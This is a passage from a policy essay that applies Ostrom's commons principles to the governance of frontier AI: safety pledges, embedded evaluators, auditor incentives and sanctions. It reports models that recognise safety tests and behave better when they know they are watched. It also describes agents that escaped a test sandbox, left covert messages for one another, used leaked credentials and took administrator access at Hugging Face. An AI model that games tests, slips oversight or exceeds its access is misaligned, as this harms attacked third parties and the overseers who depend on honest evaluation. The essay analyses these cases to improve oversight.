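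Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Shapero notes that Anthropic had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it never did. An executive also said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

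Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that a company should set aspirational goals instead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi responds by asking how far Anthropic broke its promises. That depends partly on how firm the promises were. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Readers discussing the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether earlier writing on such commitments had implied an exception for rivals that did not pause. If even people who followed the policy closely could not agree on what it promised, rivals could hardly rely on it when deciding whether to hold back.

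The stronger parts of Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, so Anthropic still ties some of its conduct to theirs.

All three companies are in effect following Ostrom's "I will if you will" strategy. But the farmers she studied could check on one another by walking along the canal. An AI company has to judge its rivals' safeguards largely from outside, so it may mistake a careful rival for a careless one and relax its own rules needlessly.

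The least careful company can also lead others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose companies rate safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's are at 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective, provided its other conditions were met. Other companies with similar clauses could then do the same. Requiring OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival stops it from becoming the worst, but does not stop safeguards across the industry from falling most of the way to the rival's level.

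Revising rules quickly is still useful in a field that changes this fast. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the 29 months before February 2026 and then five between 24 February and 8 July. Some revisions may well have corrected mistakes. In Alanya, though, a fisher who disliked the rotation had to persuade the others before changing it. The other companies that signed the Seoul commitments had no vote on Anthropic's decision, even though its old pledge had put the strongest of those commitments into practice.

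### A say for people outside the companies

Ostrom's third principle gives people who must follow the rules a say in them. In Törbel, those people would also suffer if the pasture failed. Frontier AI companies follow the rules, but much of the risk falls on others, such as hospital patients whose records a hacker might steal. An agreement that gave every company a vote could satisfy Ostrom's wording and still leave those people out, so Stern extended the principle to everyone with a stake.

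Austin similarly argues that any system for governing AI should at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers, and objects that nobody elected him to make that choice.

Austin also cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. In another, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. These figures show that many people would accept some delay, but not how much, and a poll cannot determine what a cyber test should contain.

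A serious argument for Altman's view is that delay can also hurt people who have no vote in these companies. Patients waiting for a drug have a stake in the early release of a more capable model if it would speed up the search for that drug. Their interests are a reason to consult more widely, since a company's management represents them no better than it represents the people at risk.

Companies have occasionally asked the public for help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, then trained a model on the results. This showed that a company can turn public input into a working model, but the participants had a say only in how a chatbot should answer people, not in when Anthropic should hold a model back.

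A similar group could take on that harder decision. Experts would explain what the tests had found and how uncertain the findings were, and a randomly chosen panel would recommend how much risk to accept in return for the expected benefits. The panel would be slow, but it could set limits once a year and leave the companies and their auditors to apply them to each model. A national panel would not represent people at risk in other countries.

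### Capture and expertise

Critics of industry-written rules worry about capture, where a body that should control an industry serves it instead. The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, so a strict agency risked losing customers. An AI auditor that depends on a few large clients would face the same pressure.

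Capture can begin with the design of the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework because it left the tests for CAISI to define later with the firms that would be tested. Companies could benefit from this without cheating, by arguing for tests that their models tend to pass.

Defenders of industry involvement reply that the companies have most of the people who know how to run these tests. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Testers without this expertise could make a dangerous model look safe, for example by giving it poor tools or too little time to complete an attack. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"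 as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Putting the government in charge does not guarantee the public a say either. The August framework came from the White House, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook does not work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic from the other side, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

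FINRA deals with capture by giving public members more board seats than industry representatives. This does not always work, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time. The Council on Foreign Relations therefore recommends that standards not receive any industry money. Neutral funders would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and companies would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use.

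This division makes good use of what the companies know. Their engineers are well placed to find out whether a model can shut down a power grid, and a standards body should listen to them. But expertise in testing does not give a company special authority to decide whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a blackout is acceptable. The people who would lose their electricity have a better claim to decide that.

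## Monitoring

Whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk, someone has to check that the companies stay within it. Ostrom's fourth principle calls for monitors who check both the users and the resource, and who are users themselves or answer to them. Accountable monitors had one of the strongest links with success in Cox and colleagues' review.

In AI, the users are the companies and the resource is the world's margin for accidents. Monitoring means checking what the companies do, such as whether they ran the tests they promised, and whether that margin is shrinking.

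### The farmer waiting for a turn

When the farmers Ostrom studied took turns irrigating, the next farmer in line was there to make sure the current one stopped on time, and the current one could keep the next from starting early. Such monitoring takes little effort because a breach is easy to see and the person it would harm is already watching.

Some of what AI companies do is easy to see. Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework or the test results for a new model, and satellite images show large data centres being built. Rivals can also test each other's products, and have a motive to do so thoroughly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse.

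A data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions when seen from above. Internal use is even harder to detect. A company can use thousands of copies of an unreleased model to work on its own code, and no outsider will notice unless something goes wrong.

In 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Testing the model alone will not reveal gaps in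 those procedures.

Employees are the nearest equivalent to the farmer who watches for water theft while waiting his turn to irrigate, since they see training runs and internal use at work. But a skipped test harms them less than stolen water harms the farmer, and they risk more by complaining because the company pays their salaries and often gives them shares. An outside monitor who can talk to them freely learns much of what they know with little effort.

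### Scoring companies on what they publish

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments, so academics did some of the checking from outside. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. The indicators included whether outsiders had red-teamed the company's models and whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers accepted only documents that the company itself had made public by the end of 2024, and gave it a zero on any indicator for which they found no adequate document.

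The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five averaged a little over half.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company can get full marks for publishing a good policy it ignores and no marks for guarding its weights well without saying so. Companies have good reason to withhold some security details, since these could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that the commitment on weights is a poor fit for some signatories, because they largely don't develop models.

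The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The Forum may not be the reason, since its members also include some of the richest companies and the earliest signatories. Membership probably earned some points directly, though, because two of the 30 indicators concern a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks quantified how much risk the company would tolerate. The criteria are stricter than the commitments companies made at Seoul, so a low score does not prove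 that a company broke those commitments.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies' conduct more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, eight outside experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and survey responses. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the other five, which included Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got higher than a D. No company got higher than a D on preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

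Grades based on documents are cheap to produce and help outsiders tell AI companies apart, which gives each company more reason to protect its own reputation. However, a grader who works from documents cannot find out what happens during a training run.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 several companies began giving outside evaluators internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In September Dario Amodei went further and promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

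On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026, in Chinese), Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

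METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian).

OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is more limited. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work.

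Apollo Research has the longest of the announced assignments, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert human control during training and internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

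Transluce has set out its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce's full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

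Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. If employees have to wait for permission to talk, OpenAI gives up some of the easiest monitoring available.

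The White House accord covers more companies but settles fewer details. On 3 December its six signatories agreed dates with the government's AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- **31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls
- **31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

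The board meeting is only an aim, and the companies set no deadline for an auditor to finish. Hiring may also change little at companies that already have evaluators, since OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of how it complies with the accord.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | METR's own funders | Transluce, with computing and equipment from OpenAI | The company that hires them |
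| **What they see** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk team sees | A few models and selected tests and records | Left to each company |
| **Who may publish** | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Transluce, on released models only | No agreed rule; findings go to a board committee |
| **Who may redact** | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for any non-public information | No agreed rule |

### What METR found and what Anthropic removed

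The most important result so far is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

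METR's access mattered because Anthropic had told the public less than it knew. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have struggled to reach that view.

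The main assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced its October terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

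Anthropic's redactions fit awkwardly with Ostrom's theory, in which monitors reassure the other users that it is safe to keep the rules. Here the other users are Anthropic's rivals, and the redactions exist to keep information from them. OpenAI can read METR's verdict but can't check it, though it may well trust it because METR also works inside OpenAI. A monitor with access to several rivals can tell each of them whether the others are keeping their promises without revealing their secrets.

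A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic in November for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Giving legislators a confidential copy would let people who answer to the public check the evidence themselves, rather than rely on a verdict, without giving it to a competitor.

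### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much audits depend on who hires the auditor. Many factories there must have a private firm audit their pollution each year. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, so an honest auditor risked losing the customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 factories and worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for them.

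In the reformed group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited then cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

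The researchers made several changes at once, so the effect of the choice of auditor alone is unknown. But some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were more to blame than the auditors.

The White House accord resembles Gujarat's old system, because each company hires its own auditor. The conflict of interest is clearest at Anthropic, which is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture also uses Anthropic's coding tool more widely than any other customer. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither yet existed. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges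 that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access, and can lose it much as a paid auditor can lose a client. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion. Even so, METR has published findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, which Gujarat's auditors rarely did to their clients under the old system.

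SAFA could apply the Gujarat reforms to AI, since it already plans to certify auditors. It could collect fees from every member, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat, but it would still help that companies couldn't choose their own auditors.

Repeating the tests would be harder, because evaluators of AI often disagree about what to measure. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

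### Watching the margin for accidents

These evaluators examine one company or model at a time. Nobody is responsible for assessing the combined risk from all companies and models, although incident reports and government tests provide some of the relevant information.

Cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions became public every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026, according to Сизов. Journalists reveal some cases, the companies disclose others, and some become public because a law requires a report. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange warnings in private.

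Incident counts are easy to misread without usage data. Suppose companies report 10 incidents one year and 30 the next, while hours of AI agent use grow sixfold. Incidents per hour have halved, which suggests that the companies are taking more care. But engineers have three times as many incidents to clean up, so their spare capacity to handle them may still be shrinking. A useful reporting system would need both the number of incidents and the hours of use. Companies rarely publish how much they use their own models internally.

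Companies also have little reason to report a near miss that nobody else noticed. American aviation deals with a similar problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the regulator usually waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. AI companies could report near misses to a similar body that would not name them publicly.

Government institutes can test models from several companies in the same way, which makes trends visible. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models were completing apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. It also reported that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

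These institutes answer to governments, and so at least indirectly to people at risk from AI, but they test only the models. Fuller monitoring would also measure society's defences, such as how long hospitals take to patch known software flaws or how many synthetic DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments could collect these figures without AI companies' permission.

### Models that recognise tests

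AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result, without instruction from the company. Apollo Research lists this among the main limits of testing a finished model. A factory's smoke, by contrast, doesn't change when it is measured unless the owner interferes.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly doing a task badly, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and when the researchers altered that reasoning to make the model less aware of the test, covert actions increased. The tests therefore overstated the improvement, because the model behaved better when it was more aware of being tested.

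A monitor learns less from a safety test if dangerous models can recognise it and behave well. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, it catches only 45 per cent of dangerous models, and the chance that a model which passes is dangerous rises to about 6 per cent. If they all do, that chance is 10 per cent, the same as before the test.

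Researchers can get round this by making tests more realistic, or by interfering with a model's internal workings to suppress the signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic suppressed these signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that misbehaviour increased in some cases. Monitors can also read records of a model's ordinary, unstaged work. Only someone inside the company can get those records, which is a strong argument for embedded evaluators. Apollo's plan to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use depends on such records.

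A model that suspects it is always monitored might always behave well, much as a farmer in an irrigation rotation does when the next farmer is waiting for water. A model that can tell when nobody is watching is a harder case, because it could behave well only when it is watched.

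## Graduated sanctions

When a monitor finds a breach, Ostrom's fifth principle calls for penalties that start small and rise. Other users, or officials who answer to them, impose these penalties.

### Fines on the Spanish canals

The irrigation communities of eastern Spain hired guards to catch water thieves, but fines were usually a small fraction of what a farmer could gain by cheating. Officials also considered how serious the offence was, whether times were hard and how much the offender could pay. Ostrom used the historian Thomas Glick's research on medieval records to estimate how often farmers broke the rules. In a system of about 1,000 irrigators, farmers had around 25,000 chances a year to steal water, and about 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Guards will have missed some thefts, so the true rate was higher, but most farmers evidently waited their turn.

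Such small fines would not deter a thief who cared only about money. If guards catch one theft in four, a fine has to be more than four times the value of the water to make stealing unprofitable. But on Ostrom's account, most farmers were conditional cooperators, who mainly needed to know that guards were catching cheats. A thief who paid his fine kept his place in the rotation, so he had good reason to obey the rules again. If fines had been ruinous, neighbours might have hesitated to report a friend.

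### Talk, fines or both

The Spanish cases can't show how much the fines contributed, because the same farmers also had guards, meetings and courts. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) separated the effects of talk and penalties in laboratory experiments.

Players in groups of eight received 25 tokens each per round. They could put them into a safe investment with a fixed return or into a shared one that worked like a fishery, where every extra token lowered the return on all the others. If the group put *X* tokens into the shared investment, it earned 18*X* − 0.25*X*² more than the safe one would have paid. This gain is highest, at 324, when *X* is 36. But a player who then adds one more token gains about 7.6, while the other seven lose a total of about 7.9. Self-interested players will keep adding tokens until there are 64, which cuts the group's gain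 to 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, but nothing forced players to keep their promises. Other groups couldn't talk, but a player could pay a fee to fine another. A third set talked once and could then fine one another, and some of these groups chose for themselves whether to have fines.

| Condition | Share of maximum gain | Share left after fees and fines |
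|---|---|---|
| **No talk, no fines** | 21% | 21% |
| **One discussion** | 55% | 55% |
| **Repeated discussion** | 73% | 73% |
| **Fines alone** | 37% | 9% |
| **One discussion, fines imposed by the researchers** | 85% | 67% |
| **One discussion, fines chosen by the group** | 93% | 90% |

When players could fine one another but not talk, they reduced overuse somewhat, but spent so much on fining one another, sometimes in revenge, that they ended up worse off than groups with no fines. Groups that chose their own fines did best and rarely had to use them.

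The result for groups that chose fines is less certain than it looks, because only six groups had the choice and four took it. Groups that vote for fines may also be more cooperative to begin with. The two groups that voted against fines got 56 per cent, about the same as groups that talked once and never had the option.

AI companies already talk to one another, and in laboratory experiments repeated discussion sustained cooperation fairly well even without fines. But the participants saw the group's total investment after each round, so they knew at once if someone had broken a promise. AI companies may never find out that a rival skipped a safety test.

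### Penalties in the AI agreements

None of the AI companies' joint agreements sets a penalty for breaking it. Under the Seoul commitments, 20 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but METR's comparison of published frameworks that year covered only 12 companies. METR may not have counted every document, but a company that published nothing faced no penalty except bad publicity. A missing framework is a good candidate for a small fine because it is easy to prove and easy to put right.

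The White House accord also sets deadlines without stating a consequence for missing one. When reporters asked about enforcement, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors, Duball reported. Those agencies pursue crimes and threats to national security, so they are of no use against a company whose audit is a month late. SAFA could fill this gap, but according to Stan, its planners had not set out its enforcement powers as of late September.

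The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists conditions for joining. Public documents do not make clear whether the Forum can suspend or expel a member that stops meeting them, and there is no public record of it having done so.

Expulsion would be a poor penalty because the expelled company would stop receiving the Forum's warnings about flaws and attacks. These warnings are the Forum's most useful service, and a careless company needs them more than a careful one. Suspending a member's vote while still sending it the warnings would penalize the company without making its models more dangerous.

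### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks escaped their isolated test environment. They left messages for one another in a store of software packages, used its limited internet connection to reach other websites, and searched for the answers. On 10 July an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face online. Two days later the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of its servers.

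Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

OpenAI imposed the first consequences on itself. In updates to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype model involved. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said this had caused significant costs and delays. But OpenAI decided how long to wait, and no other company had a say.

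People at other AI companies asked OpenAI for information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, called for a detailed transcript. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own findings the same day.

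Nvidia formed a security alliance with 36 other technology companies and left OpenAI out, according to Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort for open-source models. That explains OpenAI's exclusion more convincingly than a penalty does, because the alliance also didn't include Anthropic or Google, whose models had not attacked Hugging Face.

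Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. He also called for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, and for the release of details that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. No industry rule set out what OpenAI owed a company its agents had attacked.

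Customers had little direct reason to leave, since OpenAI reported no effect on their data or its products. Some American companies, including Airbnb and Coinbase, were using Chinese models for some of their work, but Straight Arrow attributes this to lower prices. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on American models blocked the work.

The most serious consequences came from governments and courts:

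- **Federal government.** On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).
- **A non-profit.** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that it wants a court order to stop OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.
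- **California.** The state sued on 16 November. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports. It is also seeking civil penalties.

None of these consequences came from a rule the companies had agreed on among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum lists advanced cyber threats among its main concerns on its *Our mission* page, but it announced no penalty for the break-in. The White House accord, which was partly a response to incidents like this one, put the same duties on all six signatories and imposed nothing on OpenAI for what had already happened.

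OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint is partly fair, because models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also got into outside systems during tests. The break-in at Hugging Face may still deserve a heavier penalty because of its size. An agreed scale of penalties would let people compare the incidents by the damage done, the warnings missed and how quickly each company admitted what had happened. Without one, a company's punishment depends largely on who decides to sue it.

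### Statements, resignations, lawsuits and investors

Public criticism can work as a penalty if a company cares about its reputation. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In its newsletter *AISN #86*, the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

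Like a small fine, the statement showed Anthropic that people had noticed. It was also well timed, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But it set no terms that Anthropic could meet to clear its name. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they would probably disagree about what Anthropic should do. The criticism also fell on a company that had made a firm promise and then weakened it. Companies that never made such a promise escaped it, so others may conclude that it is safer to promise little.

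**Staff** can put pressure on a company much faster. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and within days it did. But they used that power to bring back their chief executive, and many had valuable shares at stake. Resignations over safety have had less visible effect. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI lost a senior researcher when he left, but it also no longer had a critic of its safety record in that position.

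Warnings from staff have not always worked either. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. Duball also reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been its contact with METR and Redwood Research for their review of the break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Even if it was right, the firings may make other employees more cautious about what they tell evaluators, which would make breaches harder to find.

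**Lawsuits** can force a company to pay and to hand over documents, but they are slow. California filed its case four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. A company also has less reason to be open if its admissions become evidence against it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed the investigation by withholding details of the incidents. Litigation is therefore a useful last resort but a bad way to deal with a late report.

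**Investors** care about these lawsuits because they could lose money. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. But investors also lose money when a company delays a product, so they have a financial reason to demand a safety test only if the company would lose more by skipping it than it would gain.

### When one breach is too many

Mild first penalties suit groups that can survive a first breach, but an AI company's first serious breach might be a disaster.

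A gentle scale of sanctions can allow repeated rule-breaking. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a safety test is worth 6 to a company, monitors catch half of all skipped tests, and fines start at 2 and double each time. The expected fine for the next skipped test is then 1 for a company with a clean record, 2 after one fine, 4 after two and 8 after three. A company that considers only the next fine will keep skipping tests until monitors have caught it three times, which takes six skipped tests on average. If each skipped test carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster, six carry a combined chance of nearly 6 per cent.

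Under Ostrom's principle, penalties should grow with the seriousness of a breach as well as with repetition, so a company that knowingly releases a dangerous model can receive more than a warning, even for a first breach. But a heavy fine after a disaster comes too late to prevent it, and may exceed what the company can pay.

Mild penalties are better suited to early, small breaches, such as a late report, an incomplete log or a missed audit. These do little harm by themselves, and they can show that a company is getting careless before anything worse happens.

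The Hugging Face incident had early signs of this kind. OpenAI's agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before they reached Hugging Face. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity made the package store fail. OpenAI's security team fixed the weaknesses it had found and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

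A fine might not have changed much here, because the leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the message board and so couldn't report a danger they hadn't recognised. But a duty to report any unauthorised internet access, however harmless it looked, would have brought the facts to outsiders who might have seen the danger.

Work sometimes needs to stop before anyone decides who is to blame. Since the break-in, OpenAI has expected staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because such a pause is a precaution, it can be strict even where the penalties are mild. An industry body could require the same of all its members.

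### A possible ladder of penalties

The table below illustrates how an industry body such as SAFA could combine small penalties with strict precautions. No company has proposed it.

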